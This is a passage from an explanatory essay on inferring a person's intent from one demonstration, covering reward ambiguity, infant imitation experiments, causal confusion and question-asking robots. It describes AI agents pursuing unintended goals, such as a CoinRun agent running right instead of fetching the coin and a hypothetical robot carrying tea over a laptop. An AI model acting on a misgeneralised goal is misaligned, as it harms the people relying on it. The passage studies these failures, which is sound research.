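A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, since it makes all actions equally good. In lecture slides, Mario Martin calls the problem ill-posed for this reason and describes a common remedy of picking the reward that puts the demonstrated action furthest ahead of the second-best one. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it is chosen for convenience and gives no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

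Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and let γ be the factor by which later rewards count for less. Then the reward

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

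leads to the same best behaviour as *R*, where *s*′ is the next situation. Suppose, with γ = 1, that *R* pays 10 for putting the mug on the coaster and nothing else. Setting Φ to 4 while the mug is in the hand and 0 otherwise changes the payments to 4 for lifting the mug and 6 for placing it. The total is still 10. If the person lifts the mug and sets it on bare wood, they gain 4 and lose 4. A robot that learned the second reward would do the right thing in any room.

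Other ambiguities are dangerous when the surroundings change. Suppose that carrying the mug to the coaster succeeds 90% of the time and the mug falls on the floor the other 10%. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for a fall averages 8, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 80 for a fall. Only the average affects the decision to carry the mug, so no number of recordings at this table can distinguish the two rewards. On a slippery table where half the attempts fail, the first reward averages 0 and the second averages 40, so a robot that had learned the second would look for slippery tables.

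Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner can't tell apart rewards with the same average, and the effects of actions change in enough situations, the learned reward can be practically anything in the new surroundings. They note that the result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of each action. Requiring a simpler reward, in which a broken mug is worth the same however it broke, rules out rewards like the one above, since a person who valued a fall at 80 would have dropped the mug on purpose.

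The ambiguity is even greater in situations the demonstrator never faced. The mug recording contains no hint of what the person would do if the mug were full of hot tea. Skalse and colleagues recommend data from several environments, which for the mug means a second recording with the coaster elsewhere. Their results describe the limit of infinite data, and one demonstration contains far less.

### Telling goals from mistakes

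All these methods assume that the demonstrator chooses fairly well. Without that assumption, even the direction of a preference is uncertain. If a person's utility for an outcome is *U* and their choices follow *e*^(β*U*), then

$$e^{(-\beta)(-U)} = e^{\beta U}$$

Somebody who wants the mug on the coaster and competently puts it there behaves exactly like somebody who wants it anywhere else and reliably picks the worst option. Somebody with no preferences who moves mugs to coasters out of habit would also behave the same way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

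Ordinary slips raise the same difficulty as perverse irrationality, and they are a much more plausible explanation of the mug video. Suppose the person sets the mug down just beside the coaster. Before watching, an observer might think the person is 50 times as likely to want it on the coaster as beside it. If people miss 5% of the time, the odds after watching are 50 × 0.05 to 1, or 2.5 to 1, that it was a miss. If they miss only 1% of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 that the person meant to put it there. The recording doesn't show how often this person misses, so the observer could reach either conclusion depending on the miss rate they assume.

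The usual reply is that people infer goals from one another all day without a unique answer, because they share assumptions about what is normal, and that a robot could do the same. Skalse and colleagues partly support this by pointing out that a learner doesn't need the one true reward if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome. That may well be achievable for putting mugs on coasters in ordinary kitchens. The reply is weaker for alignment, which is concerned with situations nobody demonstrated. In those situations, candidate rewards that agreed in the kitchen can favor different actions, and the learner has to rely on assumptions that nobody has checked there.

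### Assumptions from vision-language models

Vision-language models are an obvious source of such assumptions, because they are trained on large amounts of text and images about what people do. A developer can describe a task in words and have the model judge from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. The robot then practices with that judgment as its reward.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) use 3 to 10 demonstrations to improve the task description. Their method, Demo2Reward, searches for an instruction that makes the model accept fewer failures without rejecting real successes. Given the instruction "the mug is on the coaster", for instance, a model might accept an image in which the gripper still holds the mug just above the coaster. The search leaves the model's weights unchanged and finishes before the robot starts to practise.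 Gumbsch and colleagues report better results than earlier vision-language rewards on a range of simulated tasks, and a successful transfer to a real robot. As with a written skill, a person can read the instruction and object to it. But the method starts from a task description, so the demonstrations refine a goal that somebody has already stated.

*Beyond Pixels* (2026) explains that such scores can be poor guides during practice because the models aren't trained to make them smooth or well calibrated from one moment to the next. Even a small inconsistency can mislead a learning robot. The paper's system, FLORA, learns a reward from a few demonstrations and is meant to work on new variants of the task without further training. It gives the robot continuous feedback based on the theory of the Φ terms above, which can reward progress without changing which behaviour is best.

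Both systems use several demonstrations. After only one, a model might well use background knowledge to infer "on the coaster" rather than "at this spot", but that inference would be based on how people usually use coasters, and the owner of this mug may have intended something else.

### Showing a task and merely doing it

A person who knows someone is learning from them can make a single recording much more informative. To teach "put the mug on the coaster", they could first push the coaster to a new place and then put the mug on it, a step they wouldn't bother with if they simply wanted to put the mug away.

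Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turn this into a model. An observer who sees a path *j* uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward *R*. A teacher anticipates this and favours paths that lead the observer to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose an observer who sees the plain recording gives the coaster reading a probability of 50%, and would give it 90% if the teacher moved the coaster first. With α = 1, the teacher moves the coaster with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. With α = 5, which describes a more determined teacher, the probability is 95%.

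Ho and colleagues tested the model with people recruited online. In one experiment, 59 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while others were teaching and earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. For a goal up and to the right, moving right first also fits another goal in the lower right corner, but moving up first doesn't. On two of the goals, participants who were teaching took the route that made their goal clearer in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

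In the other experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or cost points. Those doing the task took a short route. Those teaching it wandered over the safe colours and often went back and forth between them. Teachers returned to a square they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task, but won about as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths, although it treated every path as an ordinary attempt to score points.

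A learner that knows it is being taught could in principle learn even more from the same path. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats the situation as a game in which only the person knows the reward, but both the person and the robot are scored by it. This gives the person a reason to choose informative actions and the robot a reason to interpret them as informative.

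The robot can misread a demonstration when it is wrong about the person's goal. Suppose the demonstrator walks past a purple tile that had a 50% prior chance of being safe, and that nobody steps on a dangerous tile. A teacher would step on a safe purple tile 90% of the time to show that it is safe, while someone just crossing the grid would do so 20% of the time, when it happened to be on the way.

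| | Probability that purple is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Learner assumes the demonstrator is teaching | 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 91% |
| Learner assumes the demonstrator is just crossing | 1/(1 + 0.8) ≈ 56% |

A learner that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher becomes 91% confident on evidence that justifies 56%, while one that makes the opposite mistake misses some information and remains unsure. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that the literal interpretation is more robust to a wrong assumption about the person in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Their experiments with human data support this result.

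Somebody who presses a record button certainly means to teach, but may not do it well. The employee who records herself filing a taxi claim to teach a software agent may never think to show that the approver can change. An agent that expected perfect teaching would infer from this omission that Priya Shah, the approver in the recording, approves every claim.

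## Testing for intent with infants and machines

A learner who copies a successful demonstration usually behaves the same way as one who pursues the demonstrator's goal. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a demonstration that would lead them to act differently. Developmental psychologists devised several such demonstrations for children too young to explain what they think an adult is trying to do.

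### Finishing what the adult could not

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five toys built for the study. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, and another was a string of beads with a cylinder to drop it into. One group watched an adult complete the action for each toy three times. A second group saw three failed attempts at each action, in which the adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell or the beads fell outside the cylinder. The adult failed in a different way each time and showed no disappointment. A third group saw the adult handle the toys with no particular goal, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

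Children who had seen only failed attempts performed the intended act in 80% of trials, about as often as those who had seen it succeed. They also did it quickly, after 5.1 seconds on average compared with 4.0 for the other group, so they probably weren't finding it by trial and error.

However, 18-month-olds also copy movements that have no apparent purpose. Nine of the ten children who saw the adult merely handle the toys copied at least one of those movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.

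In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers fail to pull the dumbbell apart. Afterwards, 60% of the children who had watched the person pulled it apart, but only 10% of those who had watched the machine did. Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds interpret people, but not objects, as having goals. But no group saw the machine succeed, so the children may have been less inclined to learn anything from it.

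Infants might also work out what to do from the toys themselves. When a failed attempt brings the beads to the rim of the cylinder, a child may realise, without thinking about the adult's aim, that beads fit into cylinders. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) repeated three of Meltzoff's conditions with 19-month-olds in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*. They added a fourth, in which a screen hid the adult and the infants saw only how the toys were arranged before and after the act. The table shows how often infants performed the intended act.

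| What the infants saw | Meltzoff | Huang, Heyes and Charman | Same study, first action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Start and end only | not tested | 48% | 26% |
| Toys handled without an aim | 20% | 25% | 12% |
| No demonstration | 24% | not tested | not tested |

Infants who never saw the adult act did about as well as those who saw the failed attempts. Most infants who saw the failed attempts also began by doing something other than what the adult wanted, which is odd if they knew the goal. But each group had only ten infants, and the 48% wasn't reliably different from the control group's 25%. The explanation based on the toys also doesn't easily account for the results with Meltzoff's machine, which moved the dumbbell much as the person did. Neither side has settled the question, but the failed-attempt test is still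 a good design because it penalises exact copying.

### A lamp, a forehead and a blanket

Gergely, Bekkering and Király asked in 2002 whether infants consider why somebody chose an unusual method. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead while 14-month-olds watched. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the first group and 21% of the second touched the lamp with their own foreheads. All the infants also used their hands.

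The researchers argued that infants expect people to act efficiently. A woman who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason, so the method may be worth copying. If her hands are full, she has no better option, but the infant can use its hands. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model of goal inference uses similar reasoning.

In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected that seeing an adult wrapped in a blanket up to the neck distracted infants from the head movement. They first obtained nearly the original result, with 71% of infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. In a new condition, the adult wore the blanket throughout the five-minute warm-up, so the infants were used to it. Her hands were just as occupied, but 73% of infants copied the head touch. If infants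 had been reasoning about the constraint, the longer exposure should have made it more obvious. When they placed red smiley faces beside an adult with free hands, copying fell to 53%, but with 15 infants that drop could be due to chance.

Paulus and colleagues offered an explanation based on posture. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they bend forward, so the movement of an adult whose hands are also on the table matches something they can do. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that Paulus's group found the most copying when the adult's hands rested on the table, even if each hand held a ball. Fewer infants copied the adult when she raised her hands in the air, although her hands were free. But posture can't explain why infants who were used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands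 were away from the table.

Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, defend the original interpretation against some of this evidence. In several of Paulus's conditions, a large button held the blanket closed, leaving the adult's hands free underneath. Infants may not know what a button does, so they could have assumed she was holding the blanket.

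Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children in total. The adult in their studies didn't pretend to be cold, which may have made the constraint less noticeable. The head-touch experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants reason about constraints, and it shows how easily changing the demonstrator's situation also changes what the learner notices.

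### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy more than they need to. In 2005 Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees how to get food from a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, which led to the food. Six chimpanzees that began with an opaque box made a median of 59% of their insertions into the useless hole. With a transparent box, which let them see the barrier, the figure dropped to 6%. Children aged three and four copied the useless and the necessary actions alike, according to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*.

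Psychologists call copying unnecessary steps over-imitation, and adults do it as well as children. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it, including some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all of those steps, although nobody had asked them to and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

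A learner that copies a seemingly useless step may still have understood the goal. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* gives the example of clinking glasses before drinking, which does nothing for the drink but matters to the people at the table. Somebody who had never seen a heat mark on wood might also think the coaster in the mug video was useless. A robot that drops every step without a visible effect would sometimes leave out steps the demonstrator wanted.

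### Machines that learn the wrong rule

Machine learning researchers have found that a model can score well despite having learned the wrong rule. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the network may learn to brake only when the light is on. It then won't brake when driving by itself, because the light comes on only after braking starts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and colleagues, identified the general problem that an imitator may rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of on its cause.

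The demonstrator's own previous action can also mislead the network, a common error that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. If a driver switches between braking and accelerating at only 20 of 1,000 time steps, a network that repeats the last action is right 98% of the time. But if the car is stationary with the brake on, that network will keep braking and the car will never move.

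De Haan and colleagues' remedy separates the observation into factors, then trains one policy that can act on any subset of them. Ten factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, each a different guess about what caused the demonstrator's actions. The system tries some of these guesses in the environment and keeps the one that works. These trials resolve the ambiguity by providing evidence that was not available from the recordings. The researchers tested the remedy only in simplified settings, where they had added the misleading factor themselves.

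Reinforcement learning can go wrong even if the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, then put it somewhere else in the test. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same points in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent also showed it when it kept following an expert's wrong order.

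Varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coins' position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a test level. Moving the coaster between paired demonstrations helps in the same way.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to collect the coin even though the coin was at the right in every rewarded training level. The agent then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information. Such levels can reveal that collecting the coin and moving right conflict as goals, but they can't show which one the designers meant. The agent's correct choice must therefore have depended on assumptions in the algorithm.

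These experiments don't establish that large robot models make the same mistakes. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure whether a robot can pick out the demonstrated task from several possible in the same scene, and the results are mixed. For example, RoboTTT built the right circuit in most trials, while Patel and colleagues' laundry robot often misread the demonstrated fold. Both experiments used successful demonstrations, so they reveal little about whether a robot can recognise a mistake.

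### Five tests and their controls

The infant experiments suggest a more direct way to test a one-shot system. In the examples below, a two-armed robot watches a person tidy a kitchen.

| Test | Demonstration and later scene | Copying predicts | Intent inference predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed demonstration | The person misses the coaster, and the mug ends up beside it | The robot sets the mug beside the coaster | It sets the mug on the coaster |
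| Constraint | The person carries two plates one at a time, because her other hand is holding a phone | It uses one arm and makes two trips | It uses both arms |
| Accidental step | The person knocks over a sugar bowl, then puts the mug on the coaster | It knocks over the bowl | It leaves the bowl standing |
| Changed scene | The person uses a coaster, which is later gone, and a napkin is lying nearby | It sets the mug at the old spot | It sets the mug on the napkin |
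| Unstated harm | The person carries a full mug straight to the coaster, and later an open laptop is under that route | It carries the mug over the laptop | It goes round |

A robot could pass any of these tests out of habits from its training, without having learned anything from the person. Each test therefore needs a second version with nearly the same movements but a different intention, and the useful measure is the difference between the two:

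$$\Delta = P(\text{act} \mid \text{person meant it}) - P(\text{act} \mid \text{person did not})$$

In the second version of the sugar bowl example, the person tips the bowl over on purpose to empty it. A robot that copies everything might spill the sugar in 95% of trials in both versions, and a robot that always handles bowls carefully might spill it in 5%. Both have a Δ of zero. Only a robot that responds to the person's intention gets a Δ near 1. Skild AI's example of S1 and the dropped egg covers only the accidental version.

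Psychologists have a version of this test for small children. In a task from *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, an adult flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", after which the box opens. The child passes by pressing the button without flapping the lid. A learner that copied only the last action would also pass, so a test for robots should vary the order. It also has to provide the cues, because a robot that receives silent video can't hear "Whoops!" and may have no other sign that flapping the lid was a mistake.

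For the failed demonstration, the second version would show a person deliberately setting the mug down beside the coaster. Meltzoff's adult failed three times, each in a different way, which helps to show that none of the outcomes was intended. A single recording of a miss lacks this evidence unless the person hesitates or reaches for the mug again, so this test may be harder for a one-shot learner than it was for the children. The published results for HOST, MT3, RoboTTT and GEN-1.5 come from demonstrations that succeeded.

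The constraint test needs at least two comparisons. In one, the person has a free hand but still carries the plates one at a time, perhaps because they are fragile. The robot should then do the same. In another, based on Beisert and colleagues' experiment, both of the person's hands are free and something equally eye-catching is in view. Skild AI's tests in which S1 had to use its other arm came close to the constraint test, but they changed the position of the objects, not the demonstrator's reason for using one arm.

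Developers have tested changed scenes far more than anything else on the list. HOST, MT3 and S1 all cope with moved objects, and S1 also did well when testers replaced objects with others that serve the same purpose. *The Imitator Game* also tests robot models on substitution. A good control in the napkin example would be to place an important letter as close to the robot as the napkin. A robot that put the wet mug on the letter would have learned "put it on something flat".

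The control for the laptop is a chopping board of the same size. A robot that goes round both is just avoiding objects. *Deep Demonstration Tracing* trains a car to go round a truck that blocks its path, but a laptop doesn't block a mug passing above it. The robot could carry the mug over the laptop and still finish the task, so its success rate wouldn't show whether it had dripped tea on the keyboard. None of the success rates for HOST, GEN-1.5 or S1 comes from a test of this kind.

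### What alignment adds to task success

A robot needs to infer the intent behind a demonstration when the situation is new and the damage from a mistake is hard to undo, and those are the cases that matter for alignment. The tests above arguably require more than most robots need. A household robot that puts the mug on the coaster nine times in ten is useful even if it can't infer why people use coasters, because its owner can correct the tenth attempt and a wrong guess usually does little harm.

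A system then has to keep more than one interpretation of the demonstration. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the owner would strongly object to a full mug passing over the laptop. Putting the mug on the coaster is worth 10 units, or −500 if the robot took the direct route and the owner objects. Going round the laptop costs half a unit of effort, so it is worth 9.5 in either case. The direct route is worth

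$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-500) = -15.5$$

on average, so the robot should go round. A robot that kept only its most probable interpretation would expect 10 from the direct route and take it.

Going round is better as long as the chance of an objection is above about one in a thousand, so the robot doesn't need an exact probability. But it must represent the possibility of an objection, which methods that keep only one interpretation don't do.

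Skalse and colleagues' results on indistinguishable rewards imply that the recording can't supply the possibility either, because there was no laptop on the table. The limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a rule the owner wrote or a model that has learned from text and images that liquids damage electronics. But such general knowledge can also lead the machine to override a person who really wants something unusual.

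Another task in the *Early Social Cognition Inventory* tests this. An adult acts disgusted by the food the child prefers and pleased by the other one, and then asks for some. A child who prefers crackers to broccoli, for example, should hand over the broccoli. A robot also needs to let evidence about one person outweigh what people usually want, while respecting limits that this person never mentioned. These two demands can conflict, and one demonstration often won't show which should take priority.

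### When a robot should ask

Asking can settle such conflicts, but a robot that asked about every ambiguity would be useless, since every demonstration is ambiguous. What matters is whether the answer would change what the robot does. If *U*(*a*, *g*) is the value of action *a* when the person's goal is *g*, a truthful answer is worth

$$V = \sum_g P(g)\,\max_a U(a,g) \;-\; \max_a \sum_g P(g)\,U(a,g)$$

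The first term is what the robot can expect if it learns the goal before it acts, and the second is what it can expect if it acts on its best guess. The robot should ask when *V* exceeds the trouble of asking, which is 1 unit in these examples.

Suppose "the mug on the coaster" and "any cup on a coaster" are equally likely goals. If the mug is the only cup in the room, both lead to the same action, so *V* is zero and the robot should act without asking. If a teacup is closer, and the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, *V* is 10 − 5 = 5 and the robot should ask. For the laptop, *V* is only about 0.5, because going around it is nearly as good as knowing the answer. A cautious action can therefore make a question unnecessary even when one possible outcome is very bad.

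The robot also has to ask a question whose answer depends on which interpretation is right. "Shall I put the mug on the coaster?" gets a yes under both, but "Should I do the same with the teacup?" does not. Similarly, if the robot requests another demonstration, it should ask to see the task with a teacup on the table, not the original scene again.

The one-shot systems do only parts of this. HOST can request a new video but doesn't ask what a video means. *Work2Skill*'s agent can note in a skill what it is unsure about.

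After two rounds of extra teaching, Li and Brock's robot handled the oval part and the second door lock nearly every time. But this teaching came after the robot had failed. The results don't show whether it could have recognised beforehand that it needed help, an ability that would be essential if the first failure could do serious damage.

Measuring whether a robot asks questions only when it needs to takes two numbers. A tester could prepare 50 scenes in which the plausible goals call for different actions and 50 in which they call for the same action, then count the robot's questions in each set. A robot that always asks scores 50 and 50, and one that never asks scores 0 and 0. A success rate alone would favour the robot that always asks, because the person would be making every difficult decision for it.
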